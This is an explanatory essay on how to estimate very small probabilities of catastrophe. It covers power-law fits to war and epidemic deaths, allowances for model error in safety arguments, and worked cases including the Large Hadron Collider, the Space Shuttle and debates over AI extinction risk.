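### Two exponents that differ by one

In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) reviewed six papers and a book that fit power laws to war deaths. The exponents ranged from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. That mean is a density exponent, though people have since quoted it as a tail index.

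The formula that Clare and Martin give, P(x) ∝ x^(−α), describes the height of the curve at x. The chance of exceeding x is the area under the curve beyond x, and integrating lowers the power by one:

∫ t^(−α) dt from x to infinity = x^(−(α−1))/(α − 1)

The tail index is therefore α − 1, or 0.60. They put the boundary for an infinite mean at α = 2, which confirms this reading because the boundary for a tail index is 1. Clauset likewise reports his index of 0.53 as an exponent of 1.53.

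Here is how likely a larger disaster is, compared with a smaller one, under each reading:

| Times larger | Tail index 1.6 | Tail index 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 6.3% |
| 480 (from the Second World War to 8 billion) | 0.005% | 2.5% |

Confusing the two exponents makes the estimate too low by a factor equal to the ratio of the sizes, so the error grows the further one extrapolates.

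The mistake has affected an argument about AI. One forum commenter estimated about a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Another used a tail index of 1.60 to object that this implied an impossible 239% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. With an index of 0.60, the implied chance is 24%, which is high but possible. The first commenter also rejected the power law itself, arguing that a superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or no one.

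### Fitting a tail that has to end

A Pareto tail with an index below 1 has an infinite mean. If war deaths followed such a tail, the average death toll would never converge as the record grew, because a new war would eventually kill more people than all the earlier ones combined. The true mean must be finite, however, because the world's population limits how many people a war can kill.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dealt with this by stretching the scale. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, civilians included, and rescaled the tolls to the population of 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, which may have killed 13 million people, counts as about 390 million. (Clauset objects to such rescaling, which assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in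 Yemen deadlier.) They then replaced each toll y with

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where L is the threshold and H is the world's population. With H at 8 billion, a toll of 100 million hardly changes. A toll of 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.2 billion becomes 18.4 billion, and a toll of everyone becomes infinite. The stretched data have no upper limit, so an ordinary heavy-tailed curve can describe them, and reversing the formula turns the results back into real deaths.

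For rescaled tolls above 145,000, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a shape parameter of 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13, which gives a tail index of 1/1.59, or 0.63. Converting back gives an average of 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, compared with 17.7 million in the record. This estimate, which they call the shadow mean, exceeds the recorded average because even 2,000 years of history contain too few of the rare conflicts that contribute most to the true average.

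The cap reduces the risk of the very worst wars surprisingly little. With an index of 0.63, the chance of a conflict that kills at least 90% of humanity is 59% of the uncapped curve's chance of 8 billion deaths or more. The chance of one that kills at least 99% is 38% of that same uncapped chance. The fitted values imply that about 1 in 930 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least 90% of the world's people. The deadliest conflict in the data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed about 19% of the world's people.

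Cirillo and Taleb also checked whether unreliable records could have skewed their result. They removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples. This is good evidence that the recorded part of the tail is heavy, but it can't show that the same curve continues from conflicts that kill 19% of humanity to ones that kill 90%, because no sample includes a conflict that killed more than 19%.

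### Grilo's much lower estimate

Clare had earlier put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%, or about 0.0124% a year. He used a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, under which each war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion deaths. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the same forum, thinks Clare's estimate is far too high.

Grilo first counted war deaths per year rather than per war, as a share of the world's population, from 1816 to 2014. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years. The median annual extinction risk across the 100 best-fitting distributions was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. The Pareto distribution alone gave 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's estimate, so the gap between Grilo's median and Clare's estimate comes from the choice of distribution.

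Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, then turned to a record that runs from 1400 to 2000 and includes civilians. He fitted all the types of distribution again, but the results varied so widely that he put much more weight on a second method, in which he fitted Pareto curves to ever more extreme parts of the record:

| Years used in the fit | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
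| Worst 48% | about 0.01% |
| Worst 22% | about 0.001% |
| Worst 32 years | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Grilo argues that the most extreme years are the best guide to extinction, and that 32 of them should be enough. He also expects the tail to bend downwards, because deaths can't exceed the population. An uncapped Pareto curve has no such limit, so it gives the step from 8 to 16 billion deaths the same conditional probability as the step from 4 to 8 billion.

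Clauset replied to the first post that the far end of a tail is most subject to chance because it contains the fewest events, so data from a true power law will often seem to fall away too steeply there. He thought the calculations were fun but "not science", and he rejected Grilo's measure of fit as unsuitable for heavy-tailed data.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the last row of the table, which requires a tail index of about 4.4. If the true index were 0.6, an estimate from 32 independent events would have a standard error of only about 0.1. But the 32 years are not independent. Grilo attributes the worst years in the record to the Thirty Years' War, which lasted from 1618 to 1648, so nearly all of the 32 points probably come from one war. In that case, the curve falls steeply because the deaths in that war were spread fairly evenly over its years, and its steepness is almost no evidence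 of how often wars reach different sizes.

Even which years rank as the worst depends on a guess about missing records. To correct for them, Grilo multiplied the recorded deaths by about 12 for the 1630s and by much less for later centuries. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the figures behind this correction and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

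Clare conceded that his own estimate was too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Grilo's figure of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year means one such war in about 15 trillion years. Clare found that hard to reconcile with a war in Ukraine between a nuclear power and a country that NATO supports, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and military interest in biotechnology and AI. Grilo answered that the figure was a prior, not his final view, and that people have poor intuitions about tiny probabilities.

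Grilo is right about intuitions, but calling the figure a prior doesn't help much, because raising it to even one in a million would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16 million. Besides being evidence to weigh against the prior, nuclear arsenals are a reason to doubt that a curve fitted mostly to wars fought without them describes the next large war at all.

Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, objected that Grilo should have averaged the curves' probabilities instead of taking the median. As with the climate curves, the heaviest tails dominate such an average. Giving the Pareto's 0.0122% a weight of only 1% puts the annual risk above one in a million, about 19 million times Grilo's median. Grilo replied that an average ignores the low estimates, and that some of his curves gave absurdly high ones. The upper estimates in his second study reached 5% a year, a rate humanity would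 almost certainly not have survived for the 601 years of the record. That is a good reason to discard those curves, but not the Pareto, which gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving the 199 years of the first record.

Grilo's best objection to the Pareto is that, for the annual risk to be as high as 0.0122%, a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year must have at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. He calculated that figure and finds it far too high. Clare thought it high but "not ludicrously" so, and said it might mean his own estimate was about ten times too high. Cutting the estimate tenfold is much easier to defend than cutting it by a factor of two billion.

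### The same dispute over pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied their method to 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter of 1.62, equivalent to a tail index of 0.62. The standard error on the shape parameter was 0.52, so the index could easily be from 0.47 to 0.91. The shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

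*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed in reply that a lognormal distribution fits the same data equally well. He simulated 72 epidemics from a lognormal distribution and reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The fitted index also kept rising with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal tail, which gets steeper further out. A Pareto tail would have about the same index at every threshold. A power law was adequate only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

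Extending three of the published fits to 8 billion deaths, and ignoring the cap, gives:

| Curve | Share of epidemics that reach 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| Pareto above 33,000 deaths, index 0.34 | 1 in 120 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's fit above 200,000 deaths, index 0.62 | 1 in 900 |
| Lognormal above 1,000 deaths | 1 in 2,900 |

The estimate falls more when the threshold is raised than when a lognormal replaces the heavier-tailed fit above 200,000 deaths. An analyst should therefore report results for several thresholds, and distrust any single figure if the index is still changing at the highest threshold that leaves enough events to fit.

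### When an extrapolation is justified

Extending a curve beyond the record assumes that the same process produces small and large events. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for that process in the yearly death tolls of wars from 1946 to 2008. In their model, each year's toll is the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. In the civil wars, tolls often stayed level, but a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. A few rises in a row can turn an ordinary war into an enormous one. Simulations using this model reproduced the range of war sizes over the past 200 years.

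They also found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, whereas wars between states remain at risk of escalating. Fitting one distribution to both kinds would therefore combine two different tails. However, the evidence on wars between states consists of only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars, all much smaller than the Second World War.

Some process may also stop the largest wars from growing. Clare and Martin discuss two possibilities suggested by earlier research, that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population and that a war can become too complex to manage. They find neither fully convincing. But the last tenfold step, from 800 million deaths to 8 billion, differs from earlier ones. It requires killing people in remote and neutral places after many of the countries at war have collapsed, and escalation between armies doesn't obviously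 lead to that.

A second condition is that technology and politics haven't changed the process. Clauset found no detectable change in wars between states since 1823, but he doesn't think the pattern can extend much further back. In the Nautilus interview, he pointed out that a typical wait of 1,339 years for a billion-death war is short compared with human history, which contains no such war. He concluded that the rules of conflict must have changed more than 200 years ago.

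Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that conventional war has probably declined since 1950. They use Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, because the Correlates of War list of interstate wars is heavily biased towards Europe and includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. In Project Mars, wars broke out much less often after 1950, and the evidence of a decline remains strong when only the larger wars are counted. The researchers think the decline happened because the great powers learned from the Korean War to keep their conflicts limited.

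Clauset calculated that the relative calm since 1945 would have to last about another century before the Correlates of War data alone could show that it wasn't luck. His failure to find a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. If Spagat and colleagues are right, the event rate in the fourth step should be lower than one war every 1.91 years.

New weapons could still make the tail heavier. Clare and Martin think that armies in the nineteenth century probably lacked the means to threaten all of humanity, but they see no technological reason why a war now would have to stop short of extinction, given nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons. Wars could have become less frequent while the largest possible war became larger, and a single curve fitted to two centuries of data can't represent either change.

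An analyst who doubts the last step of the extrapolation can estimate it separately. Clauset's fit gives about a 6% chance per century of a war with at least 800 million battle deaths. That is 48 times the toll of the Second World War, but it requires less extrapolation than extinction does. Under a Pareto tail with an index of 0.53, such a war has a 30% chance of growing at least another tenfold, which produces the 1.7% in the first table. An analyst who puts that chance at 1%, based on what weapons can do and where survivors might live, would get 0.06% per century instead.

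## Allowing for error in a reassuring argument

An analyst who thinks a huge war would probably stop short of extinction can cut the risk of 8 billion battle deaths from 1.7% to 0.06% per century. That cut relies on an argument about what weapons can do and where survivors might live, and the argument could be wrong. It lowers the chance that a war with 800 million deaths grows another tenfold from the Pareto tail's 30% to 1%. If the analyst gives the argument a 90% chance of being right, and would return to 30% if it failed, the chance of tenfold growth is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The risk per century is then 0.23%, almost four times the 0.06% estimate.

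Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A published estimate is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument or model behind the estimate is sound. P(not A) is the model error, the probability that the argument or model is wrong. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe in that case.

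Their example is a safety report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the report convincing and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. The same correction would make no practical difference to an estimate of 10%.

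Extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt raises it, because almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that a disaster is almost certain would lower the estimate.

They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and readers should accept the published one in a billion, the probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the published figure.

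### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Someone forecasting an asteroid's path takes gravity from a general theory, builds a model from the positions and speeds of particular bodies, and calculates the path. All three have to be good enough for the purpose, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

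With values of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the chance of an error somewhere is about 2%.

History has examples of each kind of error. Lord Kelvin's estimate from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

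Error rates are hard to find. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

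These rates don't transfer directly to a safety report, because most errors, such as rounding mistakes, don't change the conclusion. An analyst who counts every flaw might reasonably set P(not A) at 10%, but must then choose a low P(X|not A), because the conclusion usually still holds. An analyst who counts only fatal flaws needs a lower P(not A) and a higher P(X|not A). Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both probabilities. Multiplying the rate of all flaws by the probability of X given a fatal flaw overstates the risk.

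### What to believe if the argument fails

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous. It removes a reason for thinking it safe, and the analyst has to fall back on whatever else they know. P(X|not A) therefore needs its own prior, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here is the total for a published estimate of one in a billion:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | 1 in 100 chance of failure | 1 in 1,000 chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 chance of failure |
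|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 910 million |

Model error hardly matters in the bottom row, because people who had no reason to fear the catastrophe before reading the report have little reason to fear it if the report turns out to be wrong. It matters more in the top row, where there was a serious reason for concern and the report was the main argument against it.

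To choose a row, the analyst needs a reference class for the catastrophe itself, or a separate argument about what would have to be true for it to happen. Error rates for scientific papers don't help with this choice.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator near Geneva that smashes protons together at record energies. Before it started, some critics feared that such machines could destroy the Earth in three ways. A collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might create a lump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. Or it might produce a black hole that slowly consumes the planet.

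Physicists' main reply is that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, already strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any accelerator can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, these bodies should have been destroyed long ago. This argument is incomplete because anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at high speed, while head-on collisions in an accelerator could create something slow enough to stay and do damage.

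In 1999 Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap for strange matter. Their analysis supported the safety case for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. They considered cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space, where the products could slow down and end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous strange matter would then destroy stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often it can form. They calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that Dar and colleagues calculated.

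In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival might be weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to notice if the planet had been destroyed. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But the correction may have been unnecessary if Thomas's reasoning about survivors is right. The correction also left the experiment looking at least as safe as before, so the episode supports a realistic P(not A) but not a high P(X|not A).

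For black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a case with several lines of defence in 2008:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck inside the Earth, which has nevertheless survived.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow fast enough to destroy dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

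Each argument covers cases in which the earlier ones fail. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But if there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken assumption that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is also about 1 in 10,000, and a fourth argument with the same assumption won't reduce it. The third argument relies on observed stars as well as theory, which makes it more valuable than another calculation of how black holes evaporate.

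Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report shouldn't settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the total risk would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A), is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

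A rough estimate of P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety report is flawed, can be built from four conditions. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, the collider must be able to make one, and the black hole must not evaporate, must lose its charge, and must grow quickly without contradicting what astronomers see. If each condition has a 10% chance, given that the report is flawed and the earlier conditions hold, P(X|not A) is 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of deaths is 65. At 30% for each condition, P(X|not A) is 0.8% and the expected number is more than 5,000. The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses, as Ord and colleagues warned. The LHC's years of safe operation can't settle the matter, because a risk of one in a million would almost certainly have produced the same safe record.

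### The Space Shuttle as a check

No one can check a one-in-a-billion estimate against experience, but Space Shuttle flights provided a check on an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

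Estimates of the failure rate for the main engines alone had a similar spread. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The officer responsible for launch safety had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, giving a base rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each would give every flight about a 1 in 50 chance of failure from the boosters alone. NASA officials answered that crewed flights were different because their probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

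This record supplies the prior that was missing for the collider. Suppose that in 1985 someone was 90% sure of the managers' argument and would have fallen back on 1 in 50 if it failed. The formula gives

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/50 ≈ 1/500

Someone 99% sure of it would have reached 1 in 4,800, which is still about twenty times the managers' figure.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses is 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. By Bayes' rule, observing exactly two losses favours the engineers' estimate by a factor of roughly 260,000, enough to overturn almost any prior trust in the managers.

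The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to calculate the risk at earlier dates. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, but it fell almost tenfold over the life of the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce Hamlin's figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A press account on the space-history site collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen.

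If the press figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the later model may overstate the early danger because its makers knew which parts had failed. In either case, the managers underestimated the risk by a factor of at least a thousand.

Before a failed booster seal caused the loss of Challenger, NASA officials had treated each successful flight as evidence of safety, even when the shuttle came back damaged. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring had failed. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman later objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood how they behaved. A count of safe flights would have missed this,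 but near failures are often the best evidence for judging an argument that failure is almost impossible.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimate how far a careful analysis would have fallen short. Before the Challenger flight, they conclude, the true risk was about five times what a detailed study could have found at the time. They find similar gaps elsewhere:

| System | Actual risk compared with known risk |
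|---|---|
| Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 times |
| Shuttle, before its 87th flight | about 3 times |
| Early Molniya and Soyuz launchers | about 10 times |
| Early Atlas launchers | about 3 times |
| Early Delta launchers | about the same |
| Nuclear reactors, core melting | 4 to 10 times |

Delta did well because its engineers had already replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor. The first full study of reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the world has had three in about 15,000 reactor-years.

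For a new but ordinary machine, multiplying a careful estimate by three to ten is therefore a sensible correction. It would be a mistake to apply those factors to a claim of one in a billion, because they come from studies that found fairly high risks, and a missed danger adds the same amount to the risk however small the original estimate was. An overlooked fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance doubles an estimate of 1 in 10,000 but multiplies an estimate of one in a billion by about 100,000.

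### Forty heads in a row

In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau argues that the possibility of error in every argument doesn't justify keeping all probabilities at or above some minimum, such as 1%. He is writing about people who doubt each specific account of how AI could cause human extinction but still put the overall chance at 1% or 5%. He thinks they wrongly assume that a small disaster in the past guarantees at least that much chance of a vastly larger one.

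Chau argues that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. The chance of 20 heads in a row is less than one in a million, and the chance of 40 is less than one in a trillion. He also describes a network with a very large number of points, where the chance that some route visits every point exactly once jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a narrow range of the number of random links added.

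He is right that precedent doesn't set a minimum probability for a far larger disaster. That probability depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, and it can be 1% or lower.

The network example is less helpful to Chau. It shows that the probability is close to 0 or 1 for someone who knows how many links there are. Someone who is 95% sure that the network is below the threshold should put the chance of such a route at about 5%. Many systems may well have thresholds of this kind, but an observer can't infer from this which side of the threshold the world is on.

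According to Chau, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that any judgement about a large system passes through a human mind, which is a small system that often errs. Nanda gave religion as an example. He said he was a firm atheist but "definitely not at 10^-20" on the chance that he would change his mind after long thought.

Chau's own coins provide a test. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the coin has two heads. The chance of 40 heads is then

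0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 0.1%

which is about a billion times Chau's figure. Nobody could be so sure of a coin that one in a trillion is the right answer for 40 heads, because that would require the chance of a trick coin to be below one in a trillion too. The possibility also becomes important quickly. After ten heads in a row, the chance that this coin has two heads is already 51%.

The probability of one particular jumble of 40 heads and tails, written down in advance by someone with no influence over the coin, stays close to one in a trillion, even though the person calculating it is just as fallible. A two-headed coin can't produce that sequence, and there is no reason to expect other kinds of trick to favour it over the trillion others. Nanda's point therefore raises the probability only of outcomes that a mistake would make likely, and doesn't set a minimum for every outcome.

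Chau gives Nanda two answers. The first is that strong evidence should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. But nobody had found the gap in the American collider's safety case during its first five years, and P(not A) is meant to cover such undiscovered flaws. The second is that the argument suits religious questions better than technical ones, and that people who use it about AI are in effect thinking theologically. That point is about their motives and doesn't affect how often technical arguments fail.

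### Chau's premise about past revolutions

Chau's argument also depends on AI being on the safe side of any threshold, which he supports with history. He writes that every scientific and industrial revolution so far brought rapid progress and then diminishing returns, long before anything like superintelligence, and that exponential progress requires exponential resources in the long run.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that slowdown. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) More computing power didn't explain the change.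 METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though the company removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. METR also observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, as the blogger Zvi highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Progress on practical work looks slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate how long a task AI can complete in messy, real conditions. Between June and October, the length of work tasks that OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. So Chau may still be right that AI will slow down, but at the end of 2026 he can't point to a slowdown that has already happened.

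Even a perfect historical pattern would include too few cases to support probabilities as low as his. If ten earlier revolutions all ran into diminishing returns, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being different. A lower prior could reduce that figure considerably, but he would have to justify it separately. None of the earlier revolutions was an attempt to build machines that think, so they are also a poor guide to how far such an attempt could go.

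### Thorstad and Chappell on the 1%

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to minimum probabilities on different grounds. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticises longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is a central moral priority. He writes that when critics say longtermists haven't supported some bold claim, longtermists often reply that the claim deserves at least a small probability, and that a small probability is enough because so much is at stake.

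His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis. The strong form that Thorstad attacks says that the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster is very high this century, perhaps 10–20%, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Longtermists care about this because surviving the present century is worth far more if later centuries are safe.

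Thorstad replies with what he calls the naming game. Anyone can invent a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There is no limit to the number of such claims, but at most a hundred mutually incompatible ones can have a 1% chance each. A specific, strong claim about the far future therefore starts with a tiny probability, and its supporters must provide evidence to raise it.

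He adds that each use of the reply makes the overall argument less probable. If an argument depends on a dozen separate claims and each gets 1% given the others, their joint probability is 1 in 10²⁴, which may be too small for even an astronomical benefit to offset.

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of Thorstad's targets, extends the formula of Ord and colleagues from probabilities to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model with 99% credence says a project is worth 1 unit, and a rival with 1% credence says it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of it from the model that is probably wrong. Chappell concludes that one can't dismiss the time of perils just by calling it "probably false", and would have to show that its probability is negligible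 or that some opposite possibility cancels it out.

In a comment on Thorstad's essay, Chappell says that Thorstad misread him. He says he used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, for readers who already found such a number reasonable. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* itself allows people to give a claim a vanishingly small credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. Chappell is inclined to respond this way to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a little money and promises an astronomical reward.

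Chappell is right about the text and the arithmetic, but Thorstad is right that the arithmetic can't supply the probability, which Chappell's reply doesn't dispute. They still disagree about how credible the hypothesis is, and on that question Thorstad's method shows less than he suggests. If each of the hypothesis's four parts has a 10% chance given the ones before, the whole has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Thorstad writes that it isn't obvious that the probability should be near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. But for the whole to be as low as 10⁻¹⁵, each part, if equally likely, would need a probability of only about 1 in 5,600. Having four parts is enough to make 1% seem high, but it doesn't make the hypothesis comparable to the carols.

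A reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* tried to show that tiny probabilities are unavoidable on either side. Anyone who gives the time of perils 10%, the reader argued, must also think that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible, which sounds just as overconfident. The reader then withdrew the objection. Suppose the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, so that it declines slowly and is never absurdly small. The chance of surviving from the first century through the Nth is then

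1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

This is the same cancellation as in Laplace's rule. The chance of lasting a million years is 1 in 10,000, whereas a fixed risk of 10% per century would make it about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. The second figure is absurdly small because it treats a constant risk as certain, which is the kind of assumption that an allowance for model error should cover.

### When a minimum is justified

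Since P(X|A)P(A) can't be negative, the formula sets a minimum for any estimate:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A)P(not A)

The minimum is different for each event. It is high only if the argument has a real chance of failing and its failure would make this particular event fairly likely. Some of the probabilities below are invented for illustration:

| Event | Chance that the argument fails | Chance of the event if it does | Minimum |
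|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket wins a lottery with 100 million tickets | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 40 heads in a row | 1 in 1,000 | certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shuttle lost on one flight, as judged in 1985 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| LHC destroys the Earth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The lottery shows why fallible people can still use very small probabilities. The draw might be rigged, but a buyer with no special information has no reason to think it is rigged in favour of their own ticket, so their chance of winning is still 1 in 100 million. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. One can't prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

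The minimum probability an analyst allows for error should also depend on how broadly the event is described. Human extinction caused by an AI system could happen in many ways, so an argument that it won't happen could be wrong in many ways. A story that specifies the system, the year and the weapon covers very few of these, so it deserves a much lower minimum. If an analyst gave 1% to every invented story, the probabilities of 101 mutually exclusive stories would add up to more than 100%.

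One of Chau's readers, who puts the probability of extinction at a low percentage, asked whether such percentages came from good arguments about particular dangers or merely from a reluctance to write zero. The formula provides a way to answer this. A person with a minimum of 1% might arrive at it by giving their reassuring argument a 10% chance of being wrong, and extinction a 10% chance if it is. Without such estimates, the minimum is only a habit. With them, other people can challenge either number.

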